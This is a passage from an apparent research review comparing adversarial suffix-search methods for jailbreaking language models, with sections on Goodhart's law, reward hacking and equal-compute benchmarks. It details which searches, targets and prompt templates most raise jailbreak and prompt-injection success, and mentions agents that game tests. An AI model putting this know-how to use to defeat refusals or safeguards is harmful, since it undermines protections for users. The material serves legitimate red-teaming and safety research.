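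A more complicated search was not always better. A genetic algorithm, which also keeps a population of texts, used more queries than the beam in 11 of the 15 cases and had a higher success rate in only one.

The best search method also depended on the query limit. When Yoo and colleagues capped the queries per review, the fixed-order methods did best at low caps, and the fuller greedy and beam searches overtook them as the cap rose. On sentence pairs, ranking the words first used queries without a corresponding benefit.

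Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular, which would explain why greedy search did so well. Their own results offer little support for this idea. On the two review datasets, greedy search trailed beam search by an average of 3.3 points on BERT but only 1.1 points on the LSTM, which is not a transformer.

Another explanation is that there was little to search. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) tried to improve attacks on BERT with estimated gradients, but this hardly helped. They then tested much simpler methods. One goes through the words once in random order, tries a single random replacement for each and keeps it if the score improves. Another keeps sampling until the label changes or it reaches a limit. The table gives success rates and average numbers of queries on film reviews, with and without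 the constraints on meaning and grammar.

| | With limits | Without limits |
|---|---|---|
| One random replacement per word | 11.5 (5) | 68.3 (12) |
| Repeated random replacements | 17.3 (15) | 98.7 (16) |
| Greedy | 20.6 (35) | 100.0 (1,112) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8 (175) | 100.0 (2,504) |

With the limits in place, the search had very few replacements to choose from. Under the similarity rule alone, Berger and colleagues found an average of 0.72 possible replacements per word in the vocabulary, and 2.63 among words that had any. The remaining rules reduced the number further. A search could try every option, so a better way of choosing could help only a little. Without the limits, the classifier was so easy to fool that nearly every method succeeded.

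Without the limits, repeatedly sampling random replacements changed 37.5% of the words in a film review, compared with 9.2% for greedy search. Random sampling could also change the same word more than once. The greedy result is much better for an attacker who wants the text to look natural, even though the success rates are close.

An earlier attack had suggested how fragile such classifiers were. In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) scored positions one at a time, then scored the replacements for each chosen position. Changing five characters this way reduced a character-level news classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing.

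Berger and colleagues concluded that these benchmarks were too easy to break and their limits too strict for useful research on search methods. Their result also weakens the case for greedy selection. If random choice does nearly as well as greedy search, a small difference between greedy and beam search is weak evidence of how they would compare on a harder problem. GCG usually shortlists 256 replacements for each position, about a hundred times the average under Berger and colleagues' similarity rule, counting only words that had at least one replacement.

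### When the proposals are already good

A more recent argument for greedy selection is that the choice among candidates matters less when the candidates are good. Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, tested this on four tasks in which a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the results so far and proposes the next change. One task was writing rules to classify breast tumours. The other three were choosing settings for an image classifier, for fine-tuning a small language model, and for XGBoost, a decision-tree method.

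Li compared greedy selection with annealing on two of these tasks, with three runs for each. On the tumour task, greedy selection averaged 95.9% accuracy in 3.3 rounds, and annealing averaged 94.1% in 6.7. The test set had only 114 cases, so the difference is about two cases. On XGBoost, both methods scored 0.931 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but greedy selection needed about 13 evaluations and annealing about 28. Running three proposers in parallel took about 33 evaluations and did no better.

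Li's explanation requires that the model's proposals stay within a narrow region and that this region contain only one peak. Annealing's ability to cross from one peak to another is useless if there is only one. If the proposals are all nearly as good as the current solution, annealing may also accept almost all of them and drift.

Narrow proposals can also miss good solutions. On XGBoost, a conventional optimiser found an unusual combination of settings that none of the language-model runs tried. That combination only tied with the best greedy run, so little was lost, but on another task a much better solution could lie outside the region the model proposes.

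None of the four tasks closely resembles an attack on a language model. They have at most 16 settings, the first round produces most of the improvement, and the proposer has learned in training which settings usually work. By contrast, GCG improves a 20-token suffix over hundreds of steps, with tens of thousands of options at each position. Its proposals are also much less informed, since Wang and colleagues found that the gradient ranks replacement tokens little better than chance. Li's argument applies better to attacks in which a language model writes the candidates, such as Sabbaghi and colleagues' search over readable prompts.

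### When greedy selection should be enough

The number of permitted edits is the easiest condition to check. Suppose a text has 20 words with three possible replacements each. There are 60 single edits and 1,710 pairs, so testing every pair would take about as long as 14 steps of greedy selection with a batch of 128. In a problem this small, greedy selection will often succeed, and looking ahead takes little computation if it doesn't. With GCG's shortlist of 5,120 edits, greedy selection may not often succeed, and looking ahead may take a lot of computation.

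Greedy selection should also do well on a large problem if the edits interact weakly, because the best edit now will usually still be useful after later edits. Weak interaction seems more plausible when replacing scattered words in a long review than when building a short suffix, where neighbouring tokens can form a phrase. The test on pairs of edits would measure how strongly the edits interact in a particular suffix search.

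Good proposals can make up for a simple selection rule, but only if they cover the region where the best suffixes are. Checking this requires an occasional run with a different proposer. If greedy search reaches about the same loss with several proposers, changing the selection rule may not lower it much either. If the losses differ widely, the search is probably missing better suffixes, though the cause could be the proposals as much as the selection rule.

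With a small budget, greedy selection can be the better choice even if it is short-sighted. At a batch of 128, 500 greedy steps use 64,000 evaluations. With the same budget, a beam of eight that scores 128 continuations of each entry can take only 62 steps, enough for about three edits per position in a 20-token suffix. Exact two-step lookahead can take fewer than four steps.

Those extra steps become less useful as the run goes on. In Xiao's experiments, the last 150 of 500 steps took 19,200 evaluations and hardly changed GCG's success rate. An attacker could use greedy selection until progress stalls, then use the remaining evaluations for restarts or for candidates the search had rejected.

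## Whether this is a case of Goodhart's law

During the last 150 steps of Xiao's GCG runs, the loss kept falling but the success rate hardly changed. Xiao calls this reward hacking, a term for behaviour that scores well on a proxy without achieving the real goal. Researchers usually treat reward hacking as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that once people optimise a measure, it stops being a good guide to the goal.

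Whether lookahead strengthens the attack depends on how Goodhart's law applies here. Sometimes improving a flawed proxy still improves the goal, but by less. In other cases the goal stops improving or gets worse, so a search that lowers the loss more effectively would leave the attack no stronger or weaken it.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975, about monetary policy. The usual wording, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways for this to happen. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe them for reward models, which developers train to predict the answers people prefer:

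- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so the highest score is partly luck.
- Extremal: optimisation leads to unusual cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Longer answers may be better up to a point, for example, but not beyond it.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together only because something else affects both. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
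- Adversarial: the system under evaluation manipulates the proxy.

The causal kind of Goodhart's law fits suffix search well. In ordinary use, a compliant opening and a useful answer go together because both are likely when the model tends to comply. A suffix can make the opening likely without changing that tendency. This may explain why, in Geisler and colleagues' example, a suffix made the target opening likely but the answer was still harmless.

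The extremal kind is also plausible, since strings of arbitrary tokens are very different from the conversations in which a compliant opening usually leads to a compliant answer. The regressional kind should affect any choice between candidates with nearly equal losses. The adversarial kind would require someone to work against the search, such as a developer who trains a model to begin agreeably and then refuse.

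### One selection step with 100 candidates

The regressional kind is simple enough to calculate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as

M = G + ξ

where M is the proxy, G is the goal and ξ is the error. In a suffix search, M could be the negative of the loss, so that higher is better, and G could measure how well the answer serves the attacker.

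Suppose a batch has 100 candidates, and that G and ξ are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. M then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the best proxy score in the batch averages 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55. Gao and colleagues give the formula for the goal value to expect behind such a score. When both means are zero, it is

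E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

The two variances are equal here, so half of the score comes from the goal and half from the error. The chosen candidate has an average goal value of 1.77.

The proxy score is therefore twice the goal value, but selection still helps a lot. A random candidate averages 0, and choosing directly by the goal would give 2.51. The chosen candidate's goal value has only about a 1% chance of being below zero. Selection helps less with a noisier proxy. If the error had a standard deviation of 3, the chosen candidate's proxy score would average 7.93 and its goal value only 0.79.

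Choosing from 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the best candidate's average proxy score to 5.45 and its average goal value to 2.72. The gap between the two also grows, from 1.77 to 2.72. A growing gap is therefore not enough to show that further optimisation does harm.

In a real search, all the candidates in a GCG batch share most of their tokens, so their errors are probably related. The selected candidate's error can also carry over to the next batch.

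### When large errors spoil the selection

With normal distributions, stricter selection always raises the average goal value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that this can change when very large errors are more common.

Suppose that goal values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that selection keeps only candidates whose proxy exceeds a threshold m. A candidate with a goal value of g needs an error larger than m − g. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, then once m exceeds 1, raising it further reduces every candidate's chance of selection by the same factor. Candidates with high goal values therefore keep the same relative advantage, and the average goal value of the selected candidates stays constant. With an average error of 0.1, that average is about 0.90, compared with 0.5 before selection.

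A power law makes very large errors much more common. If the density of the error is proportional to x^(−β), the probability of exceeding m − g is proportional to

(m − g)^(−(β − 1))

With β = 3.5, a candidate with a goal value of 1 is 5.7 times as likely to pass a threshold of 2 as one with a goal value of 0. At a threshold of 10 it is 1.3 times as likely, and at 100 the difference almost disappears. At very high thresholds, error almost entirely determines which candidates pass, and their average goal value falls back to 0.5.

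*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extended the analysis to errors that depend on the goal. In one of its examples, candidates with a low goal value tend to have the largest errors, so strict selection favours the worst candidates. The table combines cases from both papers.

| Goal | Error | Average goal value as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent of the goal | Keeps rising |
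| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the overall average |
| Power law | Power law with fewer extreme values than the goal, independent | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | Power law, largest when the goal value is low | Falls to zero |

The papers use "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it when the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top candidates, which includes the case of power-law error with a bounded goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve it for a goal that falls to its minimum, as in the last row. They call the normal case "benign" because the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the proxy among the top candidates tends to zero.

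A high overall correlation is not much protection. For errors with many extreme values, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of candidates than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

where ρ is the correlation across all candidates. With a correlation of 0.9, this is about 48%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. They also simulated a simple content recommender with a proxy that underestimated how addictive the content was. Across 100,000 settings, proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the highest proxy score reached only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

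GCG keeps one candidate in 512, so if its errors followed such a pattern, choosing by loss might do little better than choosing at random. Liao and Sun's results suggest that it does much better, because even among suffixes with low losses, the one with the lowest loss worked on about three times as many requests as the average one.

The limiting results also don't apply directly to the usual loss. That loss can't fall below zero, so the proxy has a maximum and an error can't raise it indefinitely. Some modified losses, such as TAO-Attack's, have no such bound because their refusal penalty has no lower limit.

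### Reward over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured how the score on a true goal changes as a language model is optimised against a proxy for it. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true goal. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 100,000 pairs of answers that the larger one had labelled. They then optimised the language model against these proxies using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Reinforcement learning trains the model itself to write answers with higher proxy scores.

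To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. With d as its square root, the true score R, measured from the original model's average, follows

R_best-of-n = d(α − βd)

R_RL = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the true score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

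The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.90 for 100 answers. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score is 1.18 at that point, peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers, and drops to 1.16 with 60,000, slightly below the score for 100. These coefficients are invented, but Gao and colleagues did test their best-of-n formula up to 60,000 answers, after choosing it from data on no more than 1,000.

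They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal Goodhart effect. Under the assumptions of the 100-candidate example, noise alone would never make the true score fall as the proxy score rose. Proxies with more parameters had a smaller β, and proxies trained on more comparisons generally gave better true scores. Using a larger language model barely changed the amount of over-optimisation.

Updating the proxy during optimisation should also help. If developers retrain the reward model k times and the coefficients stay the same, the formula predicts that the final true score rises by βd log k. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. Geisler and colleagues' REINFORCE attack does something similar for suffixes by updating the answers it scores as the search finds better ones.

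The measure d does not carry over simply to suffix search. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against proxy score. For a token search, the equivalent would be a plot of success against loss, measured at many points in the run.

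Xiao's curves come close to such a plot, and they show success levelling off instead of falling. But they cover only 500 steps, and Xiao notes that GCG's success rate tends to improve in irregular bursts after long flat stretches, so it might have risen again in longer runs.

The better evidence of a fall comes from transfer, which declined in the second half of Zou and colleagues' run. They attributed the decline to overfitting, which Gao and colleagues regard as a special case of Goodhart's law. But the loss had levelled off by then, so transfer declined without much further drop in loss.

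### What counts as reward hacking

Under the strict definition in the literature, a plateau is not reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions by how they rank policies, which are rules for how to act. Let J₁ and J₂ be the average total reward that a policy earns under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

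J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ is the goal, switching from π to π′ improves the proxy and makes the goal worse. A change that improves one and leaves the other the same does not count.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are equally important to its owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, no change can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If it rewards cleaning only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on it than cleaning the other two rooms.

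By this definition, the usual loss and the attacker's goal are hackable. If each suffix counts as a policy, hackability requires only one suffix that works and another that has a lower loss but fails, and Liao and Sun found many such pairs. But this only shows that a search could go wrong. Optimisation has actually hacked the proxy only if success falls as the loss improves, and Xiao's curves do not show this.

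An unhackable proxy is possible in principle. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the policies form a large enough continuous set, an unhackable proxy must either rank them exactly as the goal does or rate them all equally. Finite sets allow other unhackable proxies, and the set of suffixes of a given length is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the finite-set result by adding a technical condition on how often the policies visit each situation. The result does not show how to find a good proxy, and the target-string loss is hackable.

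*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a less strict definition, which starts from a base policy, such as a model before reinforcement learning. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when cars behave as human drivers do. But optimising it led self-driving cars to block the motorway entrances, which sped up the traffic already on the motorway and left the other cars stuck.

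*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. With the starting suffix as the baseline, a GCG run would count as reward hacking only if its final suffix worked less often than the starting one. Xiao does not report such a run.

Researchers also use the term more loosely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward over-optimisation among the term's synonyms and close relatives. Xiao's label fits this broader usage, but "over-optimisation" describes the curves more accurately because it includes cases where the true objective merely stops rising.

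### The penalty that TACS borrows

Laidlaw and colleagues also propose a way to prevent reward hacking, and TACS adapts it to choose suffixes. They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, then

(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) [(gain in proxy)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

σ_true and σ_proxy are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. It grows quickly when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely does, which is where the correlation is most likely to break down. Maximising the right-hand side therefore means raising the proxy reward without moving too far from the base policy.

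In their experiments, the penalty improved the true reward considerably. On the traffic task, the true reward was −2,280 for the base policy, −57,380 after optimising the proxy without a penalty and −1,150 with a chi-squared penalty. For a language model trained on a learned reward, the three scores were 16.37, 9.16 and 16.94. The penalised figures use whichever penalty strength gave the best true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength another way.

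The discriminator penalty in TACS follows the formula inside the chi-squared divergence, but the theoretical guarantee does not apply to TACS. Laidlaw and colleagues' base policy represents behaviour for which the proxy is known to be informative. The reference distribution in TACS instead favours candidates with a low loss and a low early-token loss, so staying close to it provides little protection if a low loss is misleading.

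The bound is also too loose to justify picking a single candidate. If the base policy chooses at random from the same batch of 100, always picking the candidate with the best proxy score gives a chi-squared divergence of 99. With r = 0.71, the penalty term is about 7.0 standard deviations while the proxy gains only 2.5, so the lower bound is negative, even though the average gain in the goal was 1.77. The bound allows for the worst possible relation between proxy and goal, so an attacker can't use it to determine whether a particular selection rule will help.

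### What an attacker can check

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the harmful form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. Developers can't show that their proxy's errors meet the conditions for a milder outcome, or tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm.

An attacker can often find the step where success peaked after the search ends, by saving suffixes during the search and using a judge to test which of them work. If success peaked at step 300, the attacker can use the suffix from that step. A developer has a harder task, because many of the effects that matter appear only after deployment and the system has to behave well every time, while an attacker needs only one success.

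In the 100-candidate example, suppose the attacker measures the goal for the ten candidates with the highest proxy scores and keeps the best. Its average goal value is about 2.4, compared with 1.77 when it chooses by proxy alone and 2.51 when it measures the goal for all 100. The proxy is therefore good enough to produce a shortlist, and measuring the goal for those ten candidates removes most of the loss from the proxy's errors.

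But a judge is also a proxy. If it wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 failures. A person can check the accepted answers by hand, as Sabbaghi and colleagues did for their transfer attack. Checking also can't help if none of the saved suffixes work, or if the attacker gets only one or two attempts at the final target.

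### Whether looking further ahead would help

Machine translation offers a clear case of a better search giving a worse result. A translation model assigns a probability to every possible output, and the search looks for the most probable one. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) developed an exact method that is guaranteed to find it. Adding a word can only lower a translation's total log-probability, so the method can abandon a partial translation as soon as its score falls below that of the best complete translation found so far.

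The test used 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human reference, and higher scores are better.

| Search | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Exact search failed because the model gave an empty translation the highest probability for more than half of the sentences. Every extra word multiplies the probability by a number below one. If a good translation has 20 words with a probability of 0.7 each, its total probability is about 0.08%, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.1% beats it. Greedy search and beam search with a moderate beam width avoided this error because they did not search thoroughly enough to find the empty translation.

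The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows that beam search improves on greedy search at first, with BLEU peaking at a beam width of 10 and then falling as the translations become too short. Gao and colleagues found a similar curve for reward models, where some extra search improved the result and much more made it worse.

Stahlberg and Byrne then removed most of the length problem by constraining exact search to the length of the reference translation. On the 48.3% of sentences tested, BLEU rose to 37.9, compared with 37.0 for a beam of 10. When exact search had to match the length of the beam's translation instead, both scored 37.0. Better search helped only when the length problem, the proxy's main fault, was mostly gone, and even then the gain was small.

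Suffix search doesn't have this length problem, because the target string is the same for every suffix. But it has a similar weakness, since a suffix can have a low average loss while the model still opens with a refusal. Looking further ahead could lead the search to more of these suffixes. Nobody can compute the best suffix exactly, so it isn't known whether the lowest possible loss would give a useful answer or the equivalent of an empty translation.

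Reinforcement learning has a related problem, in which an agent learns a series of actions that exploits the reward only at the end. For example, an agent that writes both a program and its tests could write easy tests first and then pass them. *MONA* (2025) proposes to reduce such multi-step reward hacking by optimising each action only for its immediate reward, so that the agent has no incentive to set up a later exploit. An overseer adds a reward for actions that seem likely to be useful later, which keeps the agent from becoming too short-sighted. Single-step hacking remains possible, but the paper describes it as easier to address.

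TACS has a similar structure, since it adds an estimate of future progress to the current loss and then picks the best candidate greedily. But its estimate uses gradient statistics to predict whether the next edit will lower the same loss, whereas the overseer in *MONA* judges whether an action is a sensible step towards the goal. The lookahead term may therefore help the search lower the loss, but it adds no information about whether the model will give a useful answer. A suffix search closer to *MONA* would remain greedy and choose promising candidates using a judge's assessment of the current answer.

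Lookahead can therefore close the gap between the loss that a greedy run reaches and the lower loss that a better sequence of edits could reach. But it may widen the gap between the loss and the attacker's goal, because a search that finds lower losses also has more chances to find misleading ones. The attack can still improve when that happens, as the 100-candidate example shows. Lookahead becomes harmful only if the additional errors outweigh the real progress.

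The branching experiment proposed earlier could measure this by comparing suffixes at the same final loss. Suppose greedy suffixes with a loss near 0.5 work on 40% of requests, while lookahead suffixes with the same loss work on 30%. Lookahead would then be finding suffixes on which the loss is more misleading. Lookahead could still be worthwhile if it also found suffixes with a loss of 0.3 that worked on 50% of requests.

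## What comparisons at equal computing cost show

Most of the experiments described so far compare a new method with a few older ones, and each team chose its own models, judge and budget. Two projects from 2026 each tested many search methods under the same limit on computation. Ben-Tov and Sharif used TROPT to compare 14 published methods in June 2026. *Claudini* compared 33 and then had AI agents write new ones. Neither project set out to test lookahead, but both show how far ordinary greedy search falls short when computation is fixed, and which changes improve it.

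### Counting the cost of a search

The number of steps is a poor measure of computation, because GCG scores 512 candidates per step and other methods score far fewer. Running time is also a flawed measure, because it depends on how the method is programmed. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran their own version of GCG and the open-source nanoGCG for 500 steps with identical settings. Over 45 runs each, their average losses were almost the same (0.60 and 0.63), but a run took about 60 minutes with one version and 149 minutes with the other.

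Both projects therefore count arithmetic operations. Scoring a candidate takes one forward pass, which needs about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters. Computing a gradient also takes a backward pass, which needs about 4N more per token, so it takes about as many operations as scoring three candidates. With 8 billion parameters and 75 tokens of input and target, scoring one candidate takes 1.2 × 10¹² operations, and a full GCG run of 500 steps takes about 3.1 × 10¹⁷. Ben-Tov and Sharif set their cap at 3 × 10¹⁷.

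### Fourteen methods under one cap

The four target models were Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B. On each model, every method searched for a 20-token suffix for each of 15 harmful requests from the ClearHarm set, with three random seeds per request, for a total of 180 tasks. Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the 14 methods in each task by the loss they reached, with the lowest first, and then averaged each method's ranks.

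PAL came first, followed by MAC, the version of GCG with momentum. GCG and RAL, the version of PAL without a gradient, ranked lower. To decide which gaps are larger than chance would produce, Ben-Tov and Sharif used a critical difference. For K methods and N tasks, it is

CD = q √(K(K + 1)/(6N))

For 14 methods, q is about 3.35 at the usual 5% level, so the critical difference over 180 tasks is 1.48 places. PAL's lead over GCG is just above this threshold, but MAC's lead over GCG does not exceed it.

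Even PAL's lead is less certain than the test suggests. The formula treats the 180 tasks as independent, but they reuse the same 15 requests on every model and with every seed. Averaging across seeds would leave 60 tasks, one per request and model, and raise the critical difference to about 2.6. It would also make the ranks less noisy, so PAL's lead might grow too. Ranks also don't reflect the size of a difference, so a loss lower by 0.01 counts as much as one lower by 2.

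The leading methods all select greedily, but they score fewer candidates per step than GCG. The table shows roughly how many steps each could take with the computation used by 500 GCG steps, ignoring candidates that a method discards before scoring.

| | Average rank | Candidates per step | Steps at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | about 3 | 128 | 1,970 |
| MAC | about 3.5 | 256 | 990 |
| GCG | about 4.5 | 512 | 500 |
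| RAL | about 5 | 32 | 8,050 |

PAL chooses from a quarter as many candidates as GCG and makes about four times as many choices. If that explains its lead, then GCG uses too much of its computation comparing candidates at each step. Lookahead would use even more per step, so it would have to improve each choice a great deal to be worthwhile. But PAL also samples candidates differently from GCG, and Ben-Tov and Sharif did not test batch size separately. PAL also scores four times as many candidates per step as RAL, so the gradient may not explain the whole two-place gap between them.

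Momentum may explain little of MAC's lead over GCG, because it should not help much when a search attacks a single request. The lead could instead come from MAC's batch size, which was half of GCG's. Ben-Tov and Sharif provide some evidence with McPAL, which adds MAC's momentum to PAL's settings. When they were ranked with the other 14 methods, McPAL had an average rank of 3.26, PAL 3.49 and MAC 4.03. Adding momentum to PAL improved the average rank by about a quarter of a place, and switching MAC to PAL's settings improved it by about three-quarters. Neither improvement is statistically significant.

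### Why the benchmark is not a fair test of beam search

The two beam-search methods, BEAST and AdvDecoding, ranked near the bottom, but they used less than a tenth of the permitted computation because both stop when the suffix reaches its full length. For a 20-token suffix, BEAST scores about 4,300 candidates, less than 2% as many as GCG scores in a full run.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also ranked the methods by the best loss each had reached at smaller budgets. The smallest, 10¹⁶ operations, allows only about 17 steps of GCG but should be enough for BEAST, which uses beam search, to finish. BEAST ranked higher there than at the full budget, but still behind PAL, RAL and MAC. Its lack of gradients can't fully explain its low rank, since RAL doesn't use them either. BEAST also samples likely tokens and never revises them, and either of these could explain the result.

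*Claudini* repeated BEAST's beam search until the computing budget ran out and kept the best suffix. BEAST's average loss was 13.58, compared with 4.43 for GCG. However, the task was to make the model write a random sequence of tokens, and BEAST's suffixes, which are made of likely text, may be especially bad at that.

### Whether a lower loss brought more success

Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the ranking by loss had a correlation of 0.90 with jailbreak success and 0.96 with BLEU, which they used to measure how closely the answer matched the target string. Methods that reached a lower loss therefore made the models write more of the target string.

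The leading methods came in the same order on a different task, in which Ben-Tov and Sharif optimised passages so that a search engine would return them for chosen queries. Over 96 tasks on four models that represent text as vectors, the average ranks were 2.31 for PAL, 2.48 for MAC and 3.14 for GCG. These differences are smaller than the critical difference of 2.03, so the experiment can't establish which of the three is best. The full ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the jailbreaking ranking.

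### Changing the target string helped more than changing the loss

In a second study, Ben-Tov and Sharif kept the search method fixed and changed what it optimised. They used MAC on Gemma-3-12B with the same 15 requests, three seeds and cap. They optimised each suffix for one request, then tested it on 100 others. A version of StrongREJECT trained to grade answers scored the results, and each suffix's score was its average over the 100 requests. This measures transfer to new requests, so a change could help on the original request without raising the score.

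| Change to the standard attack | Median score compared with the standard attack |
|---|---|
| Margin loss with extra weight on the first token | Slightly lower |
| Loss that ignores target tokens once their probability exceeds 60% | Lower |
| Added term for attention to the suffix | Slightly lower |
| Added term against the model's internal signal for refusal | Slightly higher |
| Target taken from a jailbroken copy of the model | More than 1.5 times as high |
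| Search started from a hand-written suffix | More than twice as high, but more variable |

The target in the fifth row comes from a copy of the model with its refusals disabled. Matching the copy's token probabilities instead of its exact words gave a similar improvement. The gain fits the explanation for GJO, since the copy's answer is closer to what the model would naturally write. MAC still chose the candidate with the lowest loss at each step, so the gain came from a better proxy rather than from lookahead.

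The first two rows give less support to the explanation that a refusal in the first token is the main problem. The loss in the second row would have chosen the right suffix in the earlier ten-token example, because under it nine nearly certain tokens could not make up for an unlikely first one. In this experiment it did worse than the standard loss, but when the search used ten requests at once, it and the attention term each reached about 1.5 times the standard attack's median. Targets from the jailbroken copy reached about 2.9 times the median. A change to the loss can therefore help, depending on how many requests the search uses.

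In the first version of *An Open Framework for Unifying and Advancing Discrete Text Optimization* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), the new target roughly doubled the median and changes to the loss brought modest gains. Both effects were smaller in the revision, although changing the target still helped more than changing the loss. Both versions tested these changes on only one model.

A hand-written prompt template mattered more than any of these changes. With a meaningless filler suffix and no search, the attack scored 2%. Putting the same filler inside the template raised the score to 72%, and optimising the suffix for one request added at most about 6 points. A high success rate with such a template is therefore weak evidence of how well the search method works.

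### Search methods written by AI agents

In *Claudini*, an agent received the 33 published methods with their results, wrote a new method, ran it under a fixed budget, read the outcome and tried again. The agents did not write suffixes themselves. Most runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

One experiment separates the quality of the search from the quality of the proxy. The attacker had to make the model produce a random sequence of ten tokens, with no request involved. The loss then measures almost exactly what the attacker wants, so a poor result is mainly a failure of the search. Each run was allowed 10¹⁷ operations. The researchers tuned the settings of 25 published methods on one model, with 100 trials per method. The table gives the average loss on new targets over five models.

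| | Published settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| TAO | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| I-GCG | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| MC-GCG, which changes several tokens at once | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| T-GCG, which adds annealing | 9.95 | not reported |
| Best agent-designed method | – | 1.85 |

(I-GCG here adjusts how gradients pass back through the model. It is a different method from the I-GCG in the TAO-Attack comparison.)

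The agents' result is the clearest evidence that ordinary greedy search misses much better suffixes. On Qwen-2.5-7B, GCG ended at an average loss of 7.62 and the best agent-designed method at 0.27, with the same computation and the same loss function. The agents' best methods closed this gap without looking ahead. They adjust weighted mixtures of tokens, starting from several points in parallel, and gradually narrow each mixture to single tokens. Because this replaces both how GCG proposes edits and how it chooses among them, the gain can't be credited to less greedy selection.

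The gain also depends on the model. On Llama-2-7B, a common target in research on suffixes, tuned GCG had the lowest loss of any method listed, at 3.05. The two agent-designed methods with the best overall averages reached 4.17 and 4.49, even though the agent had used Llama-2 during development.

Some apparent advantages over GCG came from GCG's settings. Changing several tokens at once beat GCG by 0.55 with published settings but by only 0.06 after tuning. MAC kept a lead of about 0.5. Annealing did much worse than GCG, which suggests that accepting worse candidates at random hurts performance when the budget is fixed. GCG++, an extension of GCG from the paper that introduced PAL, averaged 6.83, although PAL led Ben-Tov and Sharif's ranking. A small change to GCG can therefore help on one task and hurt on another.

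The results don't rank every idea fairly, because *Claudini* ran all methods with nearly the same standard loss. It removed TAO-Attack's penalties for refusal and replaced the REINFORCE attack's judge with a count of matching tokens. Both attacks were designed to improve the proxy, but a better proxy matters little when the target is random.

The equal budget also covers only the final runs, not the tuning trials or the roughly 100 experiments an agent needed to develop its methods. An attacker who reuses a method many times can spread that extra computation across those uses, but one who needs a single suffix can't.

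The agent-designed methods also worked on a more realistic task, in which the attacker had to make Meta-SecAlign-70B write one fixed word. This model is trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it processes. The best agent-designed methods succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned baseline. As with random targets, the loss closely matched the attacker's goal, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that need a useful answer.

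### Overfitting to one training request

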